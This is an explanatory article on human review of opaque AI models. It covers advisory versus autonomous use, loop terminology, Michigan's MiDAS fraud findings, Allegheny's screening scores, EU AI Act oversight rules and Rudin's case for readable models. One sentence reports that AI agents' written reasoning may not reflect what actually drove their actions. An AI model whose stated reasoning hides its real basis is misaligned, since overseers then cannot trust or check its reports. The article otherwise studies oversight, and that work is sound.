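# Human review of opaque AI models: advisory and autonomous use

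## What makes a model opaque, and what it means to advise or to act

An AI model is opaque if people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, even with full access to it. Banks, hospitals and government agencies use such models to help sort people and cases. This use can be advisory or autonomous, depending on what happens after the model produces its output.

A model's use is advisory if it gives a score or recommendation and nothing happens until a person decides. If the output takes effect unless someone stops it, the use is autonomous. The same model can be used either way. For example, two banks might use one model to score a loan applicant on his income, debts and payment history, and get the same score, which points towards refusal. At the first bank, the application waits until a loan officer reads the file and decides, so the use is advisory. The second bank uses the model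 autonomously, with software that refuses the loan as soon as the score falls below a threshold and sends the letter that afternoon.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, which everyday talk groups together as "the computer's decision". In the loan example, "an 18% chance of missed payments" is a prediction. "Decline" is a recommendation, reached by comparing that number with a threshold. The refusal is a decision, and the letter and the entry in the applicant's record are its execution. Someone at each bank chose the threshold, probably months earlier and for every applicant at once, so even autonomous use involves human decisions, though not one about this particular applicant.

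### Secrecy, skill and complexity

A loan officer may fail to understand a score for different reasons. One reason is secrecy. The bank may have bought the score from a company that treats its formula as a trade secret, in which case a contract or a court order could give the bank access to it. Another is lack of technical skill. The company may share the formula, but the officer cannot read code or statistics. Training would help her, and so would a colleague who can read them.

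Complexity is harder to deal with, because neither disclosure nor expertise removes it. A specialist who has the code, the training data and every number inside the model can recompute the applicant's score exactly but may still be unable to explain in plain terms why it is low. The dispute over opaque models is about this obstacle. In practice the obstacles overlap, and a company with a secret formula has some reason to describe it as complex.

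Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a simple scorecard. Everyone starts at 500, loses 80 points for each payment missed in the past two years, and loses 50 if debts take more than 40% of income. The bank refuses anyone below 450. An applicant with one missed payment and heavy debts scores 370 and is refused. Anyone can see why, and that without the missed payment he would have scored 450 and got the loan.

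A small neural network could replace the scorecard. It would pass its inputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed curve to the total before passing it on. With 200 inputs, two layers of 100 units and a single score at the end, the network has 20,000 + 10,000 + 100 = 30,100 weights. The missed payment feeds into all 100 units of the first layer, and each of those feeds into all 100 of the next, so its effect on the score depends on the other facts in the file. It may lower one applicant's score a lot and another's hardly at all. Every step of the calculation is visible, since it is all multiplication, addition and a known curve, but nobody has a description of the whole that is both accurate and short enough to hold in mind. This network is tiny compared with the large language models behind chatbots, which have billions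 of weights.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces how models have become more opaque. With older models that produce a single prediction or risk score, the techniques that raised accuracy also made the result harder to explain, though it is disputed whether a bank has to accept that trade-off. Models that write text or code added a further problem, because their output often has no single correct answer to check it against. AI agents, which carry out many steps without a person directing each one, are more opaque still. An agent handling a loan application might collect the applicant's documents, query his employer, work out what he can afford and draft the refusal. Such a system often consists of several models, one planning, one carrying out the plan and one evaluating the results, and information can be lost between them before the loan officer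 sees anything. Agents produce written reasoning as they go, but according to the paper, it may not reflect what drove their actions.

### Readable models and explanations after the fact

The scorecard is readable by design. The calculation used to refuse the applicant is itself the reason he was refused. A short decision tree, which applies a handful of yes-or-no tests in order, is readable in the same way.

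A bank that prefers the network can add a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains an output after the network has produced it. One common method changes the inputs slightly, measures how the score changes, and reports which inputs affected it most. Such methods are one kind of interpretability tool. These tools are meant to show what inputs or internal workings produced an output.

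The applicant may not notice the difference, because both banks could tell him that the main reason for their decision was a missed payment. The bank with the scorecard takes that reason directly from the calculation, while the bank with the network gets it by using another method to analyse the calculation. The result of that analysis can be accurate, incomplete or wrong, so a bank that relies on it has to check the explanation as well as the model.

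Readability also comes in degrees. A decision tree with 4,000 branches is readable in principle but too large to follow in practice. A scorecard that includes a score bought from an outside company is only as readable as that score.

### When silence turns into consent

Engineers were grading how work is divided between people and machines long before banks had neural networks. Most later scales descend from the one in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology technical report on the remote control of undersea vehicles. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set out its best-known form, with ten levels, in 2000. Five levels are enough to apply the idea to the loan.

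| Step | What the machine does | At the bank | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The officer reads the file and decides | No decision |
| 2 | Offers options, or suggests one | Her screen shows the score and "decline" | No decision |
| 3 | Carries out its suggestion once a person approves | The refusal letter waits for her click | The letter stays where it is |
| 4 | Carries out its suggestion unless a person vetoes it in time | The letter leaves at five o'clock unless she stops it | The letter goes out |
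| 5 | Acts, then informs a person afterwards, on request or not at all | The letter leaves at once | The letter has already gone |

If the human reviewer does not respond, nothing happens up to step 3, but from step 4 on the action goes ahead. Human factors researchers call step 3 management by consent and step 4 management by exception. In practice, step 3 takes the form of an approval gate and step 4 a veto window.

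Management by consent and management by exception can look almost identical on a screen, with the same letter, the same officer and perhaps the same button. The outcomes differ when the officer is ill, distracted or has 300 files to get through. Refusals she hasn't reviewed wait under management by consent but go through under management by exception, even when they are wrong. A bank can move from advisory to autonomous use by changing one default setting, without changing the model or removing anyone from the process.

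Failing to act on an advisory model's output can still cause harm. A loan applicant whose file never reaches the top of the queue goes without a loan, just as a rejected applicant does. The problem is worse for fraud alarms if suspicious payments go through until someone confirms the alarm, because the model then prevents no fraud when nobody is there to review it.

The scale is a single line on which more automation always means less human control, and this is a weakness when the model is opaque. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore split the work into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying the action out), each with its own level of automation. At the loan officer's bank, software may gather all the information and the model may do all the analysis, while the officer makes the choice. The bank counts as an advisory user only because she makes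 that choice, yet she relies on an analysis that she did not make and, if the model is opaque, cannot retrace. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than he expected.

### In the loop, on the loop, over the loop

Policy documents seldom use the engineers' numbers. They describe a person as "in the loop" or "on the loop", where the loop is the cycle in which a system takes in data and produces an effect. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, find these terms badly ambiguous and distinguish them by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the system cannot produce its result without her contribution. She is on the loop if the system would produce it anyway and her role is to correct it from outside. This is close to the test of silence, because it depends on whether the refusals would continue without the loan officer.

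Official definitions are looser. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) published a widely used set in 2020, which Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, still lists among the country's voluntary guidelines. In the PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, a human in the loop keeps full control, and no decision goes ahead without her "affirmative actions". A human over the loop, which the PDPC treats as the same as on the loop, monitors the system and can take over when something unexpected happens. When the human is out of the loop, nobody can override the system. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* add "human-in-command", the broader power to decide when and how to use a system.

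PDPC's examples show that the categories are hard to separate. It illustrates a human *over* the loop with a navigation system that offers several routes, from which the driver picks one, but this could also fairly be described as a human *in* the loop. It illustrates a human *out of* the loop with an online shop that recommends food products automatically, which it considers low in severity partly because shoppers decide for themselves what to buy. The same recommendation is autonomous for the shop, because no employee approves it, but advisory for the shopper, so classifying a system requires specifying whose decision is at stake and what it is about.

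PDPC also requires a system with a human in the loop to give that person enough information for an informed decision, such as the factors it used and their weighting. Its example is a doctor who uses AI to identify possible diagnoses. A scorecard meets this requirement by itself, but an opaque model can meet it, if at all, only through a post-hoc explanation.

The person in the loop may also have more than one job. Mitchell and colleagues find three origins for the phrase. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, they authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, they supply responses that developers can use to train the model further. A loan officer could easily have all three jobs, since she is supposed to spot bad scores and sign refusals, and her corrections may become training data. Doing one job well does not mean she does the others well.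 Her signature on a refusal shows who authorised it, but is poor evidence that anyone looked for an error.

### Before the effect or after it

When the person gets involved also matters. A reviewer checks a model's output in an individual case and can change the outcome. If she corrects the refusal while it is still a draft, the applicant loses nothing. An appeal starts after the refusal, when he may already have lost the house he wanted to buy.

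*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, treats the period before an output takes effect as the one in which a person can make the most difference. It gives the example of a system that picks out people for arrest and search. A human assessment may lead to a suspect's release, but only after the police have arrested him. The paper calls intervention before an output takes effect real-time oversight, whereas *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) classes what people do beforehand or in real time as control, which it distinguishes from oversight.

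One advantage of appeals is that applicants can add facts missing from the file, such as that a missed payment was the bank's mistake. A reviewer who reads only the file would not find these. But appeals can catch only errors that someone has noticed and has a reason to contest, and hardly anyone appeals against getting a loan they should have been refused.

Human review before a decision takes effect works only if the reviewer actually checks the model's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. An officer who agrees with a score because it came from a computer shows this bias, even when the score is right. An outside observer cannot distinguish that officer from one who agreed after reading the file, which is partly why the law has had to develop tests for when advice already counts as the decision.

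There are four main views on how organisations may use opaque models. The first is that the model should only advise, and a person should decide each case. The second is that high-stakes decisions should use only readable models, whether or not a person makes the final decision. The third is that a model may act without case-by-case review once it has done well enough in tests. The fourth is that the institution that chose the model should be accountable for the model's errors, not the reviewer it placed at the end of the process.

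## The case for letting opaque models advise while a person decides

Supporters argue that a person can make a good decision without being able to follow the model. As long as a loan officer has her own evidence about an applicant, she can compare it with the model's conclusion without understanding any of the 30,100 weights behind his score.

The loan officer often has information that the model lacks, such as a letter in which the applicant's previous bank admits that the missed payment was its mistake. Her employer could add a field for such letters and retrain the model, but the next applicant will have some other fact that nobody planned for, such as a new job that starts on Monday. The model may also predict something narrower than what the bank has to decide. For example, an 18% chance of missed payments on the requested loan is not enough to determine whether a smaller loan would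 be safe.

People can also notice outputs that make no sense. If a clerk enters a monthly income of $4,200 as $42, the network processes the figure like any other and returns a low score. An officer who knows that the applicant is a dentist will look for a typing error.

The other arguments concern the applicant and the institution. The applicant can explain himself to an officer, who can question him and give him reasons. The officer can also be held to account, which gives her a motive to be careful. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the American legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, distinguishes several roles for a person. Some are corrective, namely correcting errors, fitting general rules to particular situations and countering bias. A person may also serve as a backup when the system fails, justify the outcome, protect the dignity of the person affected or take responsibility.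 Only the corrective roles require her to be right in some cases where the model is wrong. A hearing may be worth something to the applicant even if he loses, though it is worth much less if it could never have changed the result.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. A federal judge later called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in the *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. MiDAS ran on "logic trees", fixed sequences of tests that the agency had written.

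MiDAS checked for mismatches between the wages employers reported and the benefits people claimed. When it found one, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen electronic letters had 10 days to answer, and those on paper had 14. If no answer came, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency. Some answers led to the same finding, even when claimants indicated that they had not meant to give false information. The software could not determine intent. It then sent notices demanding repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpaid sum, and could later intercept tax refunds.

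Under this design, no employee had to act for a finding to take effect, and a claimant's failure to respond counted as proof of guilt. Many claimants had stopped receiving benefits years before and had no reason to check their online accounts. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recounted in an earlier opinion in the same lawsuit that the system sometimes sent no questionnaire. Patti Jo Cahoo, a plaintiff, said she never saw hers. A year after it appeared in her account, the agency demanded $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380.

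Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that a first, partial review found 93% of the fraud findings it covered were wrong. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the full review covered 62,784 cases in which claimants had not appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the software had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 in cases that the software had flagged and passed to an investigator.

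Cases involving a person had half the apparent error rate, but the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. A reversal also did not always mean that the claimant was owed the money. The agency said that in most reversed cases the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud.

The 44% is a terrible record for human review. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report on the cases with staff involvement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), attributes 72% of the reversals to the agency's practice of averaging people's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a waitress earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining eight. Her average is $500 a week, so she appears to have hidden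 wages in eight weeks when she earned nothing. Employees who made fraud findings used the same logic trees as the software, and a person who applies the same rules to the same data will make the same mistakes.

In another 15% of the reversals, about a thousand cases, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. These cases are the best evidence from Michigan for having a person decide, and the new information came from talking to claimants, which most of the original process had left out.

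Anyone with access to MiDAS's logic trees could read them, so the case is evidence about autonomous use, not about complexity. If anything, an opaque model would have made the wage averaging harder to find.

CSG, a consulting company, had advised the agency to let MiDAS only recommend decisions and have an examiner review each one. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination", so it is far from certain that its version would have protected claimants. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies.

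### Call screeners who saw the wrong score

A child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a design much like the one Michigan turned down. From August 2016, a model gave call workers a score from 1 to 20 for most reports of possible abuse or neglect, and the worker decided whether to send an investigator. If the model scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or above, the screen labelled the investigation "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to override the label.

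For a time, a software fault fed the model zeros in place of some facts about the families, so workers saw wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study a situation that nobody could ethically create on purpose. They recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports and excluded those that the law required the county to investigate.

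Workers sent investigators in 66% of the cases that the screen labelled mandatory, but in 57% of those that had the label only because of the fault. They therefore overrode 43% of the false labels and, since the 66% covers both true and false labels, less than 34% of the true ones. This suggests that workers could tell false labels from true ones to some extent, but they still sent an investigator to more than half of the families with a false label. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, as the county investigated about 45% of reports overall.

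Workers did better when scores were too low. Among cases showing a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. Home visits supported these choices, as social workers then took on more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, against 15% of the others in that range. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of labels, because the recalculated score is only the model's estimate, while social workers decided whether to take on a family after visiting the home. The researchers found no such clear pattern for scores that were too high, at least outside the top range.

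De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why workers could correct the scores. The workers had heard the call, and they could open the county's records, which still had the correct facts where the model had received zeros. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and workers who start with the tool might not develop the same skill. The tool gave them a score with no explanation. The researchers think that showing the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from opening the records themselves.

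These reasons are informed guesses, because the researchers studied past decisions and could not vary the conditions. The type of error also matters, because the fault was in the data, which workers could get another way. If a model had the right facts but weighed them badly, checking the records would not reveal the error.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports the kind of experiment that Allegheny lacked. In a randomised trial of 4,681 cases at another American child-protection agency, teams of about five social workers could consult a risk score similar to Allegheny's for some families and not for others. Children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries when the teams could see the score, although the teams investigated the same share of reports in both groups. The teams did not always follow the scores. Their notes suggest that, with the family's history condensed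 into a number, they paid more attention to recent changes. They also seem to have considered whether a visit would help, which a risk score does not predict.

Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. The law and practical obstacles ruled out letting the algorithm decide for any group of families, so this estimate relies on modelling. The tool was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts and is closer to the scorecard than to a neural network. The trial is good evidence that advice can improve on unaided judgment, but weaker evidence that advice from an opaque model can.

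### What the AI Act requires of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to risk, adopts part of this view. Under Article 14, the provider, which builds the system, must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the wording as amended in July 2026. Oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider either builds them in or specifies them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

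The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The last column applies each point to a loan officer.

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults | She knows that the model has seen few self-employed applicants, and notices when refusals double in a week |
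| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | She knows that she may agree with a score merely because it is on her screen |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly, using the tools available | She knows what "18%" refers to and how far to trust the explanation beside it |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She grants a loan despite a low score |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts safely | She stops the refusal letters without losing the waiting files |

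Point (d) is closest to the view that a person should decide, but the overseer doesn't have to use the power it gives her in every case. A system that acts on its own can comply with Article 14 if someone is able to monitor it, reverse its outputs and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, the fifth paragraph also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The EU restricts decisions by machine alone in a different law, the General Data Protection Regulation (Article 22).

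Point (b) has drawn criticism because it requires only awareness of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and does too little about design and working conditions as causes of the bias. An officer who knows about automation bias may still have too many files to check each one carefully.

None of this is binding yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates. A stand-alone system that is on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt unless someone substantially modifies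 it afterwards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified.

The Act does not cover military AI, where the question has come up in contract talks. Anthropic sought assurances that its model Claude would not be used in fully autonomous weapons, as its chief executive explained in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The US Department of Defense rejected that limit and insisted on terms allowing any lawful use.

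### The reviewer's independence

The argument that a reviewer will correct the model's errors assumes that her judgment stays independent of the model's. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 loan applications wrong, and a loan officer would spot 60% of those errors if she studied the files. If she studies every file, she corrects 60 errors. If she studies one file in three and accepts the model's score for the rest, she corrects about 20. Her catch rate, the share of the model's errors that she corrects, falls from 60% to about 20%, but the bank's records still show a human decision in all 1,000 cases.

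Reviewers can lose their independence even when they aren't rushed. Michigan's investigators could have taken as long as they liked and still reached the software's answer, because they were applying its rules. Reviewers can also hand the checking back to a machine. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, mentions contractors who lost their work grading chatbot answers for OpenAI because they had used AI to do it.

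The call screeners in Allegheny kept some independence because they had heard the caller and could open the records themselves. Many reviewers have only the file that the model has already scored. An officer who sees "decline" before opening the file may read it looking for reasons to agree. Researchers have measured how often this happens in experiments that give reviewers deliberately wrong advice.

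## The case for using only readable models in high-stakes decisions

A loan officer who uses an opaque model can compare its conclusion with her own, but she cannot check its reasoning. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who has built models for courts, hospitals and power companies, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that organisations should use readable models when the stakes are high. She considers adding a post-hoc explanation to an opaque model a poor substitute.

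Suppose the bank explains its network with a simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation matched the network for every applicant, the bank could discard the network and use the imitation. A simpler imitation must therefore differ from the network for some applicants. If the two agree on 90% of applicants, the explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and the officer does not know which ones.

An imitation can also match a model's predictions while using different information. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data she has studied, so an imitation based on race might match the model's predictions quite well. Used as an explanation, it would indicate that the model predicted a defendant's rearrest because he is black, although the model never used his race.

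This reasoning counts against explanations that imitate the whole model. But a narrower statement, such as "with $1,000 less debt you would have got the loan", can be exactly true of a network, and the bank can confirm it by running the network again with the lower debt. Rudin replies that a better-paid job might also have been enough, and that the bank doesn't know which change would be easier for this applicant.

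Rudin argues that opaque models don't usually make far fewer mistakes than readable ones on tabular data, where each column holds a meaningful fact such as age or income. If they did, their poor explanations might still be worth accepting. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to read the models mattered more, because it exposed mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

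Her explanation is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. If the set of models with error rates within, say, one percentage point of the best is large and varied, it probably contains one simple enough to read. Rudin (2025) adds in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that noisy outcomes make this set larger. If two defendants of the same age and sex, with the same record, behave differently after release, a model that has only those facts cannot predict both correctly. Much of the fine detail in such data is chance, so a complex model gains little by learning it.

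The argument implies that an equally accurate readable model probably exists, but does not guarantee it, and finding one can take a lot of computing and expertise. Rudin wants whoever prefers the opaque model to do that work. She suggests a rule against deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker rule would make organisations report how accurate readable models were on the same task, so they would at least have to try some. Neither rule would ban an opaque model that is more accurate than the readable ones.

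### Three rules and a secret score

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It rates from 1 to 10 how likely a person is to be arrested again. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a team that included Rudin, looked for a readable alternative using records from Broward County, Florida. Their method produced this list, which a court would read from the top, stopping at the first line that fits:

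1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
2. If the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. If the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The method minimises the share of people the list misclassifies plus a penalty for each rule. In the comparison with COMPAS the penalty was 0.005, so an extra rule was worth including only if it reduced the error rate by at least half a percentage point. The method also produces a proof that no other list built from the same conditions scores better on the training data.

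Over ten rounds of testing, lists of this kind made correct predictions for an average of 66.5% of people, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS when a medium or high score is counted as a prediction of arrest. This difference is much smaller than the variation between rounds, so the two are about equally accurate, and each is wrong for about one person in three.

COMPAS is a poor test of whether complexity improves accuracy, because secrecy is the main obstacle to reading it. Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, people could probably read the model if the company published it. Better evidence comes from a comparison on the same data, in which random forests, which combine many decision trees, and several other standard methods did not differ significantly in accuracy from the rule list.

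The rule list gives a reviewer much more to check. Suppose a 22-year-old man has two prior offences on file, so the second rule predicts arrest. His lawyer then shows that one offence belongs to another man with the same name. With one prior offence, none of the first three rules applies, and the prediction changes to no arrest. The reviewer can also object to the rules themselves. The list predicts arrest for a 20-year-old man with a clean record, but not for a woman of the same age or for the same man once he turns 21.

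A reviewer may be able to check the answers on a COMPAS form but not how they affect the score. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole and afterwards found an error on his COMPAS form. He could not show that the error had changed his score, so he could not get the decision changed.

Rudin also argues that long forms lead to mistakes. She says COMPAS uses more than 130 facts. If clerks enter 1% of answers wrongly, 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130), compared with 3% for the three facts in the rule list. The company behind COMPAS, equivant, disputes her count. According to its *Official Response to Science Advances*, the risk score has only six inputs, and most of the questionnaire assesses what help a person needs. With six inputs, 6% of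 forms would contain an error. The documentation that Rudin and colleagues examined suggests that 40 answers feed into the general and violent risk scores through summary scales.

### Why advice is not enough

Rudin argues that restricting the model to advice does not solve the problem, because a reviewer still has to combine the score with facts from outside the database. COMPAS, for example, ignores a defendant's current charge. Rudin and colleagues found a man with no earlier record who faced a kidnapping charge and had the lowest possible risk score. A judge who knows about the omission can allow for the charge, but one who assumes the score includes it will leave it out of the decision. If the score did include the charge, a judge who gave it extra weight would count it twice.

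The same thing can happen at the bank. An applicant with heavy debts and no missed payments scores 450 on the scorecard and just qualifies. The loan officer then hears that the applicant's employer is closing. The scorecard has no entry for employment, so she knows the 450 doesn't reflect the news. If the bank uses the network, she can see that employment is not among its 200 inputs. But the size of his recent deposits may be, and the network may have learned to treat shrinking deposits as a sign of trouble at work. She cannot tell how much of the bad news is already in the score.

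Despite this difficulty, an opaque model's advice can still be useful. Call screeners in Allegheny County corrected some wrong scores without seeing how the tool had reached them, because they could check the county's records. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, offers a compromise in which an opaque model may support a high-stakes decision if the person making the decision can explain it without referring to the model. The model could then draw a loan officer's attention to a payslip that looks forged, since the payslip itself would justify a refusal. The officer could not refuse an applicant because of a low score, though many banks would want to use the model that way.

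### How accurate readable models are now

The simplest readable models have performed poorly in recent benchmarks. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, ranks methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess. A 400-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 91% (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). In June 2025 the top method led the best linear model, a close relative of the scorecard, by 650 points. On the November 2026 leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), which covers 51 datasets, an opaque neural network called Kumo-Tabular ranks first and leads the best linear model by about 1,000 points. On average, the best method for each dataset had an error 31% lower than the linear model's.

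Rudin considers linear models too simple. In a linear model, each extra year of age must change the predicted risk by the same amount, but the actual risk of rearrest falls with age and then levels off. She prefers additive models, which give each fact its own curve and add up the results, and computer-optimised decision trees. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but less accurate when the outcome depends on many facts in combination. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines, a type of additive model, were among the best at predicting quantities. Methods that aim for the shortest models took significantly longer to train.

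In medicine, apparent differences in accuracy can come from the data. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared ten models, including an explainable boosting machine and two large pretrained networks. Target leakage means that the inputs reveal the answer, as when a model "predicts" heart disease from the fact that someone already takes heart medication. As the title indicates, the reported accuracy came from this leakage rather than from the choice between readable and opaque models.

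Credit scoring has become a harder case for Rudin. She cites Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair Isaac and reported in 2001 that an elaborate scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. In a 2018 competition on credit data, a readable model did as well as the opaque ones. But *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that the leading pretrained networks had a broad advantage across credit datasets, although the gap was smaller on a few. If that advantage holds for a bank's own applicants, the bank could use the network under Rudin's stricter rule.

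Benchmarks may understate what readable models can do because they fix the data in advance. This excludes gains like the one Rudin saw in New York, where reading the model led people to correct the data. However, some models that count as readable are hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that additive models that also include pairs of facts often produce curves too irregular for a practitioner to check against what she knows. His simpler version was about as accurate as standard additive models on six benchmarks, and nearly as accurate as the models with pairs.

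### Images, text and language models

Rudin concedes that complex neural networks dominate for images and language. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so these tasks have little of the noise that makes many models equally good. Her reason for expecting one of them to be simple therefore does not apply.

Rudin still thinks that parts of such a network can be readable. She describes one that identifies birds by comparing parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures. It might label a bird a clay-colored sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of clay-colored sparrows in the training pictures. These networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones they were adapted from. A viewer can see which parts the network matched, but its learned measure of similarity is harder to inspect.

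Decision trees cannot take a letter or a medical note as direct input, as *ACT* (2025) points out. One way round this is to have a language model write decision rules as computer code, which then runs without the model, as Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026) do in *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*. A bank could read and test the rules before refusing anyone. However, the rules need structured facts, and if a second language model extracts those facts from the applicant's letters, part of the decision is opaque again.

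Guide Labs, an AI company, has tried to make the language model itself more readable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents the company's Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion weights. Before the model produces its next words, its calculation passes through a layer that represents human-readable concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000. The layer adds the concepts' contributions to an unlabelled remainder, so a user can see how much each concept affected the output. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models built with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In the company's tests, the penalty for adding the concept layer did not grow with scale.

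This is good evidence that developers can build some readability into a language model with modest drawbacks, but such a model is still much less readable than a rule list. An officer could learn that the concept "missed payments" pushed the output towards refusal, but a large neural network would still have computed how strongly that concept applied to the applicant's letter.

### Gaming and misuse

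Publishing a model's rules may help people to game them. Rudin replies that a model people can game probably has a design fault, since improving a credit score ought to mean becoming a better borrower. That is a good answer for missed payments, because applicants avoid losing points by paying on time. It is less convincing for the scorecard's debt limit, because an applicant might get under it by moving a loan into his brother's name. Fraud detection is a harder case still, because criminals would study the rules to avoid them.

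Reviewers may also use a readable model badly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. In the first experiment, the model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants either saw its formula or did not. Everyone with a model saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so differences between these groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

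People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely than people who had the eight-fact model with its formula hidden. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this mistaken price than people who could not.

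The second experiment, with lower prices, gave the same result. In the third, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the formula made no significant difference to how well they corrected the mistake. In the fourth, the formula again made people worse at correcting the mistake, except those who had been warned that the apartment was unusual. The researchers suspect that the formula's details distracted participants from the unusual number of bathrooms. The participants were members of the public using a single model, so trained loan officers might do better.

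The researchers had learned from reading the formula that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. Readability may therefore help people who test a model before use more than reviewers who see its outputs one at a time.

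## The case for letting tested models act without case-by-case review

If reading a model mainly helps the people who test it, thorough testing might make reading it unnecessary. The philosopher Alex John London made this argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure how lithium steadies mood. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false.

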